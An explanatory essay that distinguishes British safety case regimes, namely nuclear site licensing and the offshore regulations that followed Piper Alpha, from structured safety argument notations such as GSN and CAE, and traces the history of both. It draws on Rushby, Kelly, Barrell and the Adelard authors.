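# Safety case regimes and safety argument notations: how AI writing conflates them

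## What a safety case regime is and what an argument notation is

A safety case is a written justification that a hazardous installation, vehicle or computer system is safe enough to use. The practice developed in Britain, where the law requires operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms to produce one. Engineers also write safety cases for railways, military aircraft, medical devices and other systems that can kill people when they fail. Since 2024, writers on frontier AI (general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones available) have proposed that AI developers write safety cases too, citing the older industries as precedent.

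The term "safety case" is used for two separate inventions. The first is a safety case regime, a body of law under which an operator must submit a justification of safety to a regulator and keep to it, enforced by inspection and sanctions. The second is a way of writing a structured argument, in which lower claims or evidence justify each claim. People often write these arguments in an argument notation, a set of symbols and rules for writing or drawing them.

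### Four things called "safety case"

In practice, these terms cover at least four things: a legal duty, the document an operator submits to meet it, the argument in that document, and a diagram of the argument. They are easy to confuse because one project can contain all four.

Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, an operator must not run an oil or gas production platform in British waters without first preparing a safety case, sending it to the regulator at least six months ahead, and obtaining the regulator's acceptance.

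In those regulations, "safety case" means a document "containing the particulars" that the regulations list. Other bodies define its scope differently. In *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors issued in June 2026, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, uses the term for "the totality of the documentation" with which an operator demonstrates safety, and also for any part of it that reaches the regulator. A Ministry of Defence procedure distinguishes the safety case from safety case reports, and lists the review of the case and the approval of the reports as separate items.

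A safety case's argument is the reasoning in its documents. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes a structured argument as a hierarchy of steps, each justifying a local claim with evidence or lower-level claims. In ONR's example of a typical nuclear claim, the fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products in normal operation and in anticipated faults. An engineer might split this into one claim about normal operation and another about the faults, then support each with calculations, test results and operating records. The engineer would also have to explain why that evidence is enough and why the list of anticipated faults is complete.

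That reasoning would fit in two paragraphs of prose or in a diagram with the main claim at the top, the narrower claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. The safety case report for the RAF's Tornado aircraft contains such diagrams. *Goal Structured Notation (GSN)* (2004), an annex to the report, explains the symbols, evidently for readers who did not know them.

An organisation can have a safety case that does little of what it is meant to do. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls the loss of the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan in 2006, when a hot pipe ignited leaking fuel and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave's official review found that operators at RAF Kinloss did not know the original case existed, and that only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full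 access to it. ONR reproduces these findings for its inspectors.

A diagram can likewise be correctly drawn while its argument is weak. ONR also reproduces a list of "traps" by Tim Kelly of the University of York, who did much to develop the best-known notation. One trap is to draw a box claiming that all identified hazards have acceptable mitigations, with a pointer to the hazard log, when the mitigations are less straightforward than that. Another is what Kelly calls "the illusion of pictures", in which complex, coloured graphics make the people who draw and view them over-confident, though the number of boxes doesn't show how good the reasoning is.

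### How a regime works

Four terms recur in the law and in writing about it.

The duty holder is the company or person legally required to control the risk and justify its safety. Offshore, this is the operator of a production platform or the owner of another type of installation, such as a drilling rig. On a nuclear site, it is usually the company that holds the site licence. The duty holder may pay consultants to write the safety case, but ONR states that the duty holder remains legally responsible for ensuring it is adequate.

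Goal-setting regulation states the required result and leaves the method to the duty holder. Prescriptive regulation specifies the method, as in Rushby's example of the old rule that rivet holes in boilers should be drilled, not punched. *Explaining “Safety Case”*, by Hopkins, describes how a presidential commission examined the defects of the prescriptive American regime after the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico and heard evidence about goal-setting regimes elsewhere, including Britain's. A goal-setting regime still contains many fixed rules. The offshore regulations set deadlines for submission, require the duty holder to have independent verifiers examine safety-critical equipment, and list the topics a safety case must cover, but they do not specify how thick a firewall must be.

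The goal is usually ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The duty holder must keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a new valve costs £1.2 million and would prevent harm that an analyst values at £1 million. The company would leave the valve out on an ordinary cost-benefit test, but would very probably have to fit it under ALARP because the cost is not grossly higher than the benefit. The duty also continues after start-up. If an offshore activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the duty holder must reduce that risk to as low as reasonably practicable, stop the activity in the meantime if necessary, and notify the regulator within 24 hours of acting.

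Permissioning gives the regulator a veto. *Permissioning and licensing*, published by Britain's main workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that under a permissioning regime certain activities can start or continue only once HSE has given consent, issued a licence or letter of conclusion, or accepted a safety case or safety report. (A safety report is the equivalent of a safety case for the most hazardous onshore chemical sites.) In the nuclear industry, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can set hold-points, which are stages in a project that the licensee may not pass without ONR's formal consent.

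The regulator keeps its veto after it first accepts a safety case. Offshore, it can direct a duty holder to revise an accepted case and, if the revisions are inadequate, suspend the case, which shuts the installation down. The duty holder must review the case thoroughly at least every five years. It must also follow the procedures described in the case, and can face criminal prosecution if it does not. Under the previous version of the regulations, operating without an accepted safety case was an offence, according to HSE guidance.

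*Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case* (Conlin, Brabazon and Lee, 2003) describes the prime purpose of a safety case as demonstrating to the regulator that the duty holder has effective means of ensuring safe operation. Under the offshore regulations, the safety case must likewise contain enough to "demonstrate" that the management system is adequate, that the duty holder has identified every hazard capable of causing a major accident, and that suitable measures control the risks. This demonstration need not be an explicit argument with numbered claims.

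### What a notation does

The two dominant notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came from the University of York in the 1990s, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which came from the consultancy Adelard. A GSN diagram shows goals (the claims), the sub-goals that support them, the strategy that links one level to the next, and, at the bottom, "solutions", which are items of evidence. Other symbols record context, assumptions and justifications.

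Kelly (2003) explained in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that GSN was needed because the arguments in safety cases were often poorly communicated and readers struggled to follow them. A notation therefore succeeds if people who use it understand an argument better, or find its faults more reliably, than people who read the same argument in prose. Whether the plant then has fewer accidents is a separate question, because that depends on much more than the notation.

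Nobody enforces the rules of an argument notation, so an engineer who breaks them produces a bad diagram but commits no offence. A working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional body, maintains the rules of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021) describes the working group as a volunteer group. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) contains the rules, which define the symbols and offer guidance to the people who own, write, read and approve arguments.

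| | Safety case regime | Argument notation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The duty holder, by law | Nobody, unless an author chooses the notation or a customer asks for it |
| Who can refuse | The regulator, by withholding acceptance, consent or a licence | Nobody by virtue of the notation; a reviewer may reject the argument |
| What happens on breach | The activity may not start, or must stop; the duty holder may face prosecution | The diagram is malformed or unclear, and someone redraws it |
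| What is written | A document covering topics fixed by law, in whatever form the duty holder chooses | Claims, reasoning and evidence, linked by defined symbols |
| What would count as success | Fewer and less severe major accidents; risk as low as reasonably practicable | Readers who understand the argument better and find more of its faults |

### Either can exist without the other

For decades, duty holders satisfied safety case regimes with ordinary prose. The University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, an account of the notation's influence on industry, records that before GSN safety cases relied "almost exclusively upon narrative text". York has an interest in making the earlier practice look backward, but Rushby gives a similar history, in which a nuclear plant's safety case was essentially a narrative about its design and the reasons for it. He quotes three York researchers,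 including Kelly, who wrote in 1995 that they invariably had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the argument. They often found a convincing one, but the law had not required duty holders to set it out so that readers could follow it without this work.

ONR expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, but it tells its inspectors not to insist on "any specific approach or notation". Inspectors are told to judge whether the logic and the evidence demonstrate safety, so a licensee could meet that standard without using diagrams.

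Conversely, anyone can draw a structured argument without a regime requiring it. Rushby's introductory example uses GSN's shapes but concerns no real system. Its main claim is just "C", and its evidence is "E1" to "E3". He also reconstructs the argument that seems to underlie part of DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial airplanes. DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit rationale for them. Rushby proposes that one group of objectives is meant to support the claim that the software's high-level requirements correctly represent the requirements of the wider system, and he works out how each objective might contribute. Aviation law governs the airplanes, but no manufacturer had to submit Rushby's argument, and no authority could refuse it.

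Even a complete safety case for a nuclear task can be outside the regime. *Autonomous Systems’ Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) presents one for a robot that surveys a pond of spent reactor fuel. ONR and the nuclear site operator Sellafield Ltd commented on it. But the robot was hypothetical, so ONR had no operation to permit or forbid.

### The error, and a complication

The error that the shared name invites is to take evidence that a regime worked as evidence that a notation works, or the reverse.

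If major accidents become rarer after a country adopts a safety case regime, that is some evidence for the regime as a package, including the duty, the submission, the regulator's veto, the inspections and the threat of prosecution. It is not evidence that GSN makes arguments clearer, because the operators may have written their safety cases entirely in prose. An experiment in which engineers find more mistakes in an argument when they see it as a diagram would support using the notation, but it would not show whether a regulator with a veto prevents explosions. Similarly, evidence that readers misunderstand GSN diagrams would not count against offshore law.

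Safety case regimes may work because they make operators reason explicitly about what could go wrong, and a notation may make that reasoning more explicit still. If so, a regime's success would lend the notation some support. But this explanation needs its own evidence, ideally from operators under the same law, some of whom wrote structured arguments while others wrote narratives. Accident counts from before and after a new law can't provide that evidence, because the law changes who is responsible, who checks and who can refuse approval, all at the same time.

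Safety case regimes and argument notations are not entirely separate, because structured arguments grew partly out of regulated nuclear work. Rushby traces the idea to the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design whose safety-critical shutdown system relied on computers, and engineers working on the safety case found that they had no good way to fit computers into it. Kelly introduced GSN against the background of a shift in European regulation from compliance with prescriptive codes to well-reasoned arguments from developers and operators. ONR's guide now defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence", and in the next sentence uses the same term for the whole body of documents. A British nuclear safety case today can thus be both a legal submission and a structured argument, and nobody can tell from the site's accident record alone how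 much each contributed to safety.

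## 1957 to 1992: how nuclear and offshore law came to require safety cases

British law came to require safety cases by two routes. In the nuclear industry, the duty developed within the site licence after a reactor fire in 1957. Offshore, the government created it with a single set of regulations in 1992, four years after explosions and fire on an oil platform killed 167 people. Both regimes required operators to justify safety in writing and let them largely choose the form, but operators answered to the regulator in different ways.

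### The duty inside the nuclear site licence

In October 1957 fuel caught fire in a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, where the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Radioactive iodine escaped through the chimney and settled on farmland, and officials stopped the sale of milk from the area. The Authority, a state body, judged the safety of its own reactors, and no outside inspectorate licensed them. Rushby traces the British nuclear industry's use of safety cases for plant design to the years after the fire.

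Parliament passed a first licensing Act in 1959 and consolidated the law in the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The 1965 Act required anyone installing or operating a reactor to hold a nuclear site licence, except the Authority, which had run Windscale. The minister had to attach to each licence whatever conditions he thought necessary or desirable for safety, and could add more later. A licensee who broke a condition committed an offence.

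Rushby also writes that legislation introduced in 1965 required the industry to produce safety cases. It did so only indirectly. The Act creates the licence and the power to attach conditions to it, and those conditions impose the duty to produce a safety case. The Act does not define a safety case or list its contents.

Under the standard conditions that ONR attaches to licences today, the licensee must have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, from design and construction through to decommissioning. For any operation that may affect safety, it must produce a safety case that demonstrates the operation is safe and identifies the limits within which the plant must stay, such as a maximum temperature or pressure. Those limits become operating rules, which staff must follow. The licensee must also control modifications to the plant according to their safety significance and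 review its safety cases periodically.

Licensees must give ONR the safety documents it specifies, but ONR does not formally accept every nuclear safety case. It can instead block the activity itself by refusing permission to proceed past a hold-point.

These conditions are later than the Act, so their wording cannot show what a licensee had to write in 1965, and Rushby cites no text for that date. He does say that plant design was the dominant issue in the early "narrative" safety cases, whereas in process industries such as chemicals and oil the main safety concern was often the management system. The offshore regulations of 1992 also emphasize the management system.

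### Robens, Flixborough and Seveso

The offshore regime was part of a wider change in British safety law. Nineteenth-century Acts often dealt with one hazard at a time. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery and blocked the only mineshaft, and 204 miners suffocated underground. Rushby recounts that Parliament responded by requiring every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. Such a rule guards against a repeat of the accident, but a mine owner can comply with it and still overlook hazards that have not yet caused a fatal accident.

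In 1972 a government committee chaired by Lord Robens recommended instead that the people who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, under goal-setting regulations and "reasonably practicable" standards. No recent disaster had prompted the committee's work. Its report was the basis for the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the general statute under which ministers later made the offshore regulations.

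Disasters at chemical plants then led lawmakers to require written safety justifications. In 1974 an explosion destroyed a plant at Flixborough, in eastern England, and killed 28 workers. The newly created HSE drafted regulations that would have required hazardous sites to produce what Rushby calls, in essence, a safety case. In 1976, before the regulations became law, a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin. The European Community adopted a directive that drew on the British draft and required a "safety report". Britain implemented the directive through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 (CIMAH).

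CIMAH did not apply offshore. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Barrell (1992) traces the older offshore law to an inquiry into the collapse of the exploration rig *Sea Gem*. The inquiry's findings led to a 1971 Act that created the post of offshore installation manager, with powers and responsibilities like those of a ship's master. Later regulations dealt separately with emergency procedures, construction and other topics. Barrell ran HSE's new offshore division and was in charge of carrying out the reforms he described. His paper is still useful because he wrote it while the regulations were in draft and answered the objections companies were then raising.

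### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and concluded that the first explosion probably followed a gas leak that began when the night shift started a pump, unaware that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas from pipelines connected to other platforms then fed the fire. Many of the dead had gathered in the accommodation block, where smoke overcame them. Poor communication between shifts and poor emergency planning were among the causes, and a rule about equipment alone would not have addressed them.

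Cullen's report appeared in November 1990 with 106 recommendations, and the government immediately accepted all of them. According to HSE, the central one was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should prepare a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance. Cullen also called for a single regulator for offshore safety, goal-setting regulations in place of the existing rules, and a larger role for workers in safety.

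Two of Cullen's ideas met resistance when HSE consulted on draft regulations in early 1992. One was the "temporary safe refuge", a place on the installation where people could survive a fire while they waited to leave. Barrell reports complaints that the draft was too prescriptive and too closely tied to large production platforms. HSE conceded that Cullen had mainly analysed platforms like Piper Alpha. It said the duty holder should decide what refuge its installation needed and demonstrate in the safety case that it was adequate. However, HSE kept the principle of minimum standards and refused to make everything negotiable case by case.

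Companies also complained about the emphasis on quantified risk assessment, in which analysts estimate how often hazardous events will happen and how much harm they will do. Barrell defended it as an aid to ranking risks and questioning existing practice, to be used alongside engineering judgement. Both disputes were about how much freedom a goal-setting regime should leave companies, and in both HSE kept some fixed expectations.

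### The 1992 Regulations, step by step

Ministers made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* on 16 November 1992, and most of them came into force on 31 May 1993.

The duty holder was the operator of a fixed installation or the owner of a mobile one. The 1992 Regulations defined the operator as the company that the oil concession holder had appointed to run the installation or, if it had appointed nobody, the concession holder itself, so a fixed installation always had an operator. When an installation changed hands, the law treated the previous operator's or owner's compliance as the successor's own.

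A fixed installation needed a safety case at the design stage, another for operation and a third before abandonment. A mobile installation needed its own safety case. Two or more installations also needed one for a "combined operation", in which they worked together temporarily and the activity on one could endanger people on another. Barrell explains that HSE chose the submission points so that it could discuss a project with the duty holder before anyone made an irrevocable decision. Under the 1992 Regulations, the duty holder also had to prepare the abandonment safety case, submit it six months ahead and have it accepted. The 2015 version still uses this sequence for production platforms.

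Schedules to the 1992 Regulations listed what each kind of safety case had to contain. The list for operating a fixed installation had 14 items, including the operator's name and address, a description of the installation with scale diagrams, a plan of its location, the maximum number of people on board, and a description of the pipelines that could cause an accident. It also required performance standards and a demonstration based on the results of risk assessment. A separate regulation covered the management of health and safety and the control of major accident hazards. "Major accident" included the collision of a helicopter with the installation and the failure of life support for divers, as well as fires and explosions.

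According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), the duty holder had to show that it had adequate systems for managing health and safety. It also had to show that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risks to personnel from major accidents to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The burden of proof was on the duty holder.

The 1992 Regulations defined acceptance of a safety case as HSE notifying the sender that it was "satisfied with the case for health and safety made out in the safety case". In accepting a safety case, HSE did not certify the installation as safe or take over responsibility for it. Barrell repeated Cullen's view that responsibility lay first with operators, because only they could run effective safety systems on their own installations.

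This formal acceptance went beyond the onshore law, and Barrell had to defend it. He wrote that reports under CIMAH were "merely required to give certain information", whereas an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements for safe operation were adequate. He thought it would be inconsistent for a regulator to demand a demonstration and then decline to say whether it had succeeded. He added that offshore workers were unusually exposed, since they lived beside the hazard and could not simply leave, and so deserved extra assurance. His first point is a persuasive explanation of why a regulator that requires a demonstration should also judge it, though it doesn't show that the regulator's judgement will be any good.

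Departing from the health or safety procedures in an accepted safety case was already an offence, but the 1992 Regulations allowed two defences. The first applied when following the procedure would not have served people's health and safety and there was too little time to revise the safety case. Suppose the safety case required the crew to go to the refuge by a particular stairway, and smoke filled that stairway during a fire. A manager who sent them another way would have this defence. The second applied when someone else's failure to co-operate had caused the breach and the accused had taken all reasonable precautions.

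Existing installations had a transitional period. Hudson's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* explained that operating one without an approved safety case would become an offence after the end of November 1995. The delay was meant to give HSE time to assess the safety cases, and operators still had to submit them on time. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reported that 214 of the 215 safety cases for existing installations and designs arrived on time, and that the other, from Norway, was a day late.

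### What else changed with the regime

The safety case was one part of a larger reform. The main changes that accompanied it were these:

- The regulator changed. In April 1991 HSE's new Offshore Safety Division took over work that the Departments of Energy and Transport had done. According to Barrell, it started with about 100 staff, had 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors, and aimed for about 400 by April 1994. The government promised to raise its funding from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95.
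- HSE gained stronger legal powers. The *Offshore Safety Act 1992* extended the purposes of the 1974 Act to the safety of offshore installations, pipelines and the people working on them. HSE could then enforce offshore law in its own right, and ministers could replace older rules with goal-setting ones.
- Workers gained protection and a right to a say. A second Act of 1992 made it unfair to dismiss offshore employees for acting as safety representatives. Operators also had to consult the workforce on safety cases, normally through the installation's safety committee.
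- Companies had to arrange audits of their safety management systems. Barrell describes these as periodic examinations, carried out independently of line management, that would question the company's standards as well as its compliance with them.
- Equipment changed. The Department of Energy introduced regulations on emergency pipeline valves in 1989, and companies altered existing platforms and new designs on their own initiative.
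- Further regulations followed. Rules of 1995 on management, as HSE explains in its guidance to them, replaced prescriptive requirements with objectives. Another set that year dealt with fire, explosion and emergency response.
- Independent verification came slightly later. The 1992 Regulations as first made have no regulation on it. Rules on design and construction introduced it in 1996, and their *Explanatory Note* also records additions to the contents of the safety case.

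Offshore managers had trouble separating the influence of the Safety Case Regulations from other influences on safety management. Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 offshore companies for HSE's 1995 evaluation. Nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 said the main influence had been the Cullen report. Some interviewees thought the shock of Piper Alpha itself had been the biggest single influence, and some large producers pointed to the spread of international management methods within their businesses.

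The answers are recollections from a small sample, and a company that credits the Cullen report may be describing preparations for regulations that it knew were coming. Still, the answers make it hard to attribute the later fall in offshore accidents to the safety case document alone, since the industry also gained a new inspectorate, new valves and new legal protection for its workforce.

The survey also found that the managers' most common worry was a return to prescriptive regulation. They mostly had in mind the 1995 rules on fire and explosion and the accompanying code of practice. One manager thought that the supporting regulations threatened to weaken the safety case.

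### What the 2005 and 2015 versions changed

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced the 1992 regulations on 6 April 2006. They kept the sequence of preparation, submission and acceptance but reduced the number of separate safety cases. Mondaq's *New Safety Case Regulations for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* explains that a duty holder planning a new installation would send HSE a design notification. HSE did not have to accept the notification, but the duty holder had to take proper account of HSE's comments. An operator abandoning a fixed installation no longer wrote a new safety case but revised the existing one to cover each phase of the work, and HSE had to accept the revision.

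The 2005 version also required each safety case to summarise how the duty holder had consulted safety representatives. The regulator could check this summary, whereas previously a company might have consulted its workforce without recording the outcome. The terms "production" and "non-production" mostly replaced "fixed" and "mobile", classifying installations by what they do instead of by whether they move.

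The 2015 version followed a European directive on offshore safety adopted in 2013, after the Macondo blowout. The main addition, described in Oil and Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*, was the protection of the marine environment and coastal economies from pollution, though protecting the workforce remained the primary aim. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the duty to follow the safety case therefore expanded to cover procedures that may affect the environment as well as people. A joint competent authority, made up of HSE and the government's energy department, took over the role that HSE had held alone.

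By this time a safety case was meant to last as long as the installation. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains that the five-year limit for reviewing it runs from its first acceptance or from the last thorough review. Revising the safety case to cover a material change does not restart the five years, so an operator can't postpone the full review through a series of smaller revisions.

### What form the document had to take

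Details varied between industries, but Rushby lists five things that a safety case would generally include:

1. The system or activity it covers, with its scope and its context or environment.
2. The management system that keeps it safe.
3. Evidence that the company has identified the risks and controlled them, and that the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. The laws, standards and policies that apply, with evidence of compliance.
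5. Independent assurance that the evidence is sufficient for the application.

The offshore rules fit this list fairly well. The descriptions, diagrams and plans in the Schedules cover the first item, and the regulation on management covers the second. The required demonstrations cover the third. They also cover part of the fourth, because the management system had to be adequate to ensure compliance with safety law. The fit was weakest for the fifth item, because in 1992 the law required arrangements for audit but did not yet require independent verification.

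Rushby's list does not include an explicit argument. A document could contain all five items and still leave the reader to work out how the evidence supports the conclusion.

The law did not require a safety case to set out its argument in a particular structure or notation. The 1992 Regulations define a safety case as a document containing the listed particulars, and neither the headings nor the opening words of any item in the Schedules mention an argument, a hierarchy of claims or a notation. Of the 14 items for operating a fixed installation, two begin by requiring the operator to demonstrate something, while the others begin by requiring such things as names, descriptions, plans and particulars. The nuclear licence conditions similarly require documentation that justifies safety and leave its layout to the licensee.

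The offshore text comes closest to requiring an argument in its definition of acceptance. HSE had to be satisfied with a "case for health and safety" that the document had "made out", and making out a case requires giving reasons. To show that a refuge would protect the crew, for instance, an operator might report how often serious fires were likely to occur, how long the walls would withstand one and how long an evacuation would take. An assessor could combine those figures and judge whether they were enough. An operator that clearly explained how the figures supported its conclusion would presumably have an easier time with the assessor, but it could do so in ordinary paragraphs.

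Nuclear engineers had already found that narrative safety cases worked less well as designs became more complex. By 1992, some of them had spent more than a decade developing a structured alternative, but the offshore regulations did not include it when they took effect.

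## 1978 to 1998: how structured arguments and their notations developed

Structured safety arguments grew out of Britain's choice of reactor in the late 1970s. Its advanced gas-cooled reactors were running late and over budget, and the country was considering a switch to the American pressurised water reactor (PWR), which had a computer-based shutdown system. Rushby recounts that engineers could not fit those computers into the British safety case, so they decided to require an argument explaining how the evidence showed that the plant met its safety goals.

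### Why software did not fit a narrative

A narrative about a plant's design can work well enough for pumps and pipes, because engineers know from records how often such parts wear out, and a spare pump gives some protection when the main one fails. Software does not wear out, and Bishop and Bloomfield (1995) observe in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* that every software fault is a design fault. The fault is usually in the program from the start and does no harm until a particular input triggers it, so a spare computer running the same program has the same fault.

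In their model, a program's reliability depends on the number, size and location of its faults, and on the inputs it receives. A large fault is one that many inputs can trigger. The same program may therefore run for years in one plant and fail soon after installation in another.

Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, mention a limit of 0.0001 on the claims that testing could justify and attribute it to the practicalities of testing technology. Claims beyond that limit are difficult because they require so many tests. If a shutdown system fails on one demand in 10,000, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is 0.9999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% only after about 30,000 tests. An engineer would need that many realistic tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the system is no worse than this. Each further factor of ten in reliability takes ten times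 as many tests.

Engineers therefore had to combine test results with other evidence, such as mathematical proofs about the code, records of how the programmers worked and experience with similar systems. An argument has to explain how much each item contributes and what happens to the conclusion if one proves wrong, which a list of the evidence doesn't do.

The British PWR went ahead as Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, after a public inquiry. Bloomfield and Bishop trace the methods of their consultancy, Adelard, to the time of that inquiry, when they and their colleague Froome were involved with the reactor's primary protection system, which detects dangerous conditions and shuts the reactor down.

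This early history depends heavily on the participants' memories. Rushby cites no document for the 1970s episode, and he thanks Bloomfield, along with Tim Kelly and John McDermid of the University of York, for information about the early history. Bloomfield and Bishop say that Adelard's concepts first appeared in writing in SHIP, a European research project of the 1990s. Because the published record starts more than a decade after the problem arose, it is hard to judge from it how much of the later method the Sizewell engineers had already worked out.

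### Toulmin's model of argument

Engineers who wanted to set out an argument could borrow from philosophy. In 1958 Stephen Toulmin published a model of how people reason in fields as different as science, law and management. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, describe four of its parts, which a simple example can illustrate:

- The claim is the statement that the arguer wants others to accept, such as "this valve will close when the pressure exceeds 70 bar".
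- The grounds are the particular facts behind it. The valve closed in each of its last 200 tests.
- The warrant is the general rule that leads from the facts to the claim. Valves that close reliably in tests also close reliably in service.
- The backing is the support for the warrant, such as operating records for valves of the same type.

The warrant is the most useful part for a safety engineer. A reviewer may accept all 200 test results and still reject the claim, because the tests used clean gas and the pipeline carries sand. If the author doesn't state the warrant, the reviewer has to guess it before challenging it.

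Adelard's Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation keeps Toulmin's claims, calls his grounds "evidence", and combines his warrant and backing under "argument". In York's Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a goal is a claim, a strategy serves largely as a warrant, and solutions supply the grounds.

It is uncertain how much Adelard took from Toulmin. Bishop and colleagues say they based their approach on his work and their experience of real safety cases. In 2010, however, Bloomfield and Bishop wrote that the approach was similar to Toulmin's but "developed somewhat independently". In 1995 they had listed the sources of SHIP's argument structure as mathematical logic, formal methods, fault trees and the Safety Argument Manager, a software tool from York. The York researchers had started by applying Toulmin's model, so some of his influence may have reached Adelard through them.

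Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence was unfortunate. In logic, the form of an argument can be checked separately from its subject. Anyone who accepts that A implies B, and accepts A, must accept B, whatever A and B stand for. Toulmin gave up this separation because he was interested in subjects such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may disagree about the premises. Rushby would rather adapt classical logic to the uncertainties of engineering than abandon it. Bloomfield and Bishop take nearly the opposite view, writing that context and assumptions are often complicated and best captured in narrative, and that reasoning can rarely be reduced to a flow chart.

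Both sides accept that a safety argument cannot be a proof. Nobody can test every path through a program of even moderate size or know everything about the environment in which it will run. The argument is "inductive", meaning its premises strongly support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Rushby notes that there is no generally accepted way to measure the strength of such an argument, so reviewers have to use judgement.

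### Adelard: from SHIP to ASCAD

SHIP was part of a European research programme on major industrial hazards. Its researchers reasoned that if all software faults are design faults, methods for dealing with software faults might also work for design faults in a whole plant.

In their 1995 paper on the SHIP project, Bishop and Bloomfield defined a safety case as documented evidence that gives "a convincing and valid argument" that a system is adequately safe for a particular use and environment. They wrote that the concept had grown out of the nuclear industry and gave the British chemical regulations of 1984, known as CIMAH, as an example of its wider use. They said SHIP had "formalised and extended" the concept.

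By 1995, the legal document and the engineers' structured argument already shared a name. CIMAH, which SHIP cited as support, required a report on dangerous substances, the installation, its management and possible major accidents. SHIP added the requirement to link claims to evidence by stated rules, which was not in CIMAH.

A SHIP safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, an argument connecting them, and an inference rule that justifies the connection. The rule depends on the type of argument. A deterministic argument uses logic, for example to prove that two computers exchanging messages can never get stuck waiting for each other. A probabilistic argument uses statistics to combine quantities such as component failure rates. A qualitative argument applies criteria such as compliance with a standard.

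The evidence for a claim can itself be a lower-level claim with its own argument, so the structure can have as many levels as the system needs. The structure can also combine different types of argument. In one of Bishop and Bloomfield's examples, a deterministic argument shows that a system is safe if at least two feed pumps are always available. A separate calculation estimates the chance that fewer than two will be available. If that chance is 0.001 a year, the engineer can claim a 0.999 probability of safe operation each year.

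Bishop and Bloomfield also wanted an argument to hold even if part of it was wrong. They proposed supporting a claim with two separate chains of reasoning, each sufficient on its own. One chain might rest on a proof about the design and the other on test results. This protects the claim only if the chains share no assumptions, because an error in a specification that the proof and the tests both use would undermine both chains.

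After SHIP, the work continued in QUARC, a British nuclear research project that four nuclear companies helped fund. Bishop and Bloomfield describe the resulting method in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (1998). The engineer makes separate claims about attributes such as accuracy, response time, security and behaviour on failure, and leaves out any attribute that does not affect safety in the application. Each subsystem can have its own safety case, which supports the safety case above it.

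They recommended developing the safety case alongside the design, partly for commercial reasons. At Darlington, a Canadian nuclear station, assessing the software of the reactor protection system took about 50 person-years, probably more than developing it took. The assessment also delayed the reactor's start-up, which cost many millions of dollars in lost income. A company that planned its argument early could avoid designs that would be hard to justify to a regulator later. A veto like those of the British regimes therefore gave companies a reason to want better arguments.

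In 1998, Adelard set out the full method in its safety case development manual, ASCAD, which used CAE to structure the argument. The manual incorporated other nuclear research, including work on maintaining safety cases over the long term and an analysis of the arguments for PWR pressure vessels. It repeated the SHIP paper's definition, which Bloomfield and Bishop later called customary. CAE can be drawn as a diagram, but it leaves room for long written explanations of why the evidence supports a claim.

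### What York found in industrial safety cases

McDermid's research group at York was working on a tool to help engineers manage safety arguments. In 1995, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported in *Safety Case Development* on current practice they had seen in the aerospace, automotive, nuclear and rail industries. Rushby quotes this paper's observation that readers had to extract the argument for themselves, even when the argument was convincing.

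The researchers partly blamed the format. A safety case was normally a single linear document that summarised the results in many others, and only careful human review kept the references consistent. It could contain so much detailed analysis that the main argument was hard to find. Calculations often appeared without their formulas or assumptions, so anyone updating the data had to work these out again. The researchers also found "surprising inconsistencies" between analyses of the same system.

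Wilson and colleagues wrote that a project usually had a few key people who knew the system thoroughly, including the assumptions behind its design, and that much of this knowledge never reached the safety case. The omission might matter little while those people were available to answer questions, but safety-critical systems stay in use for a long time.

In the researchers' experience, the skill of safety engineers normally produced safety cases that were sound, "if not obviously compelling". They thought poor structure might conceal flaws or, more likely, lead to new ones during maintenance, and they described the problems as certainly a matter of cost.

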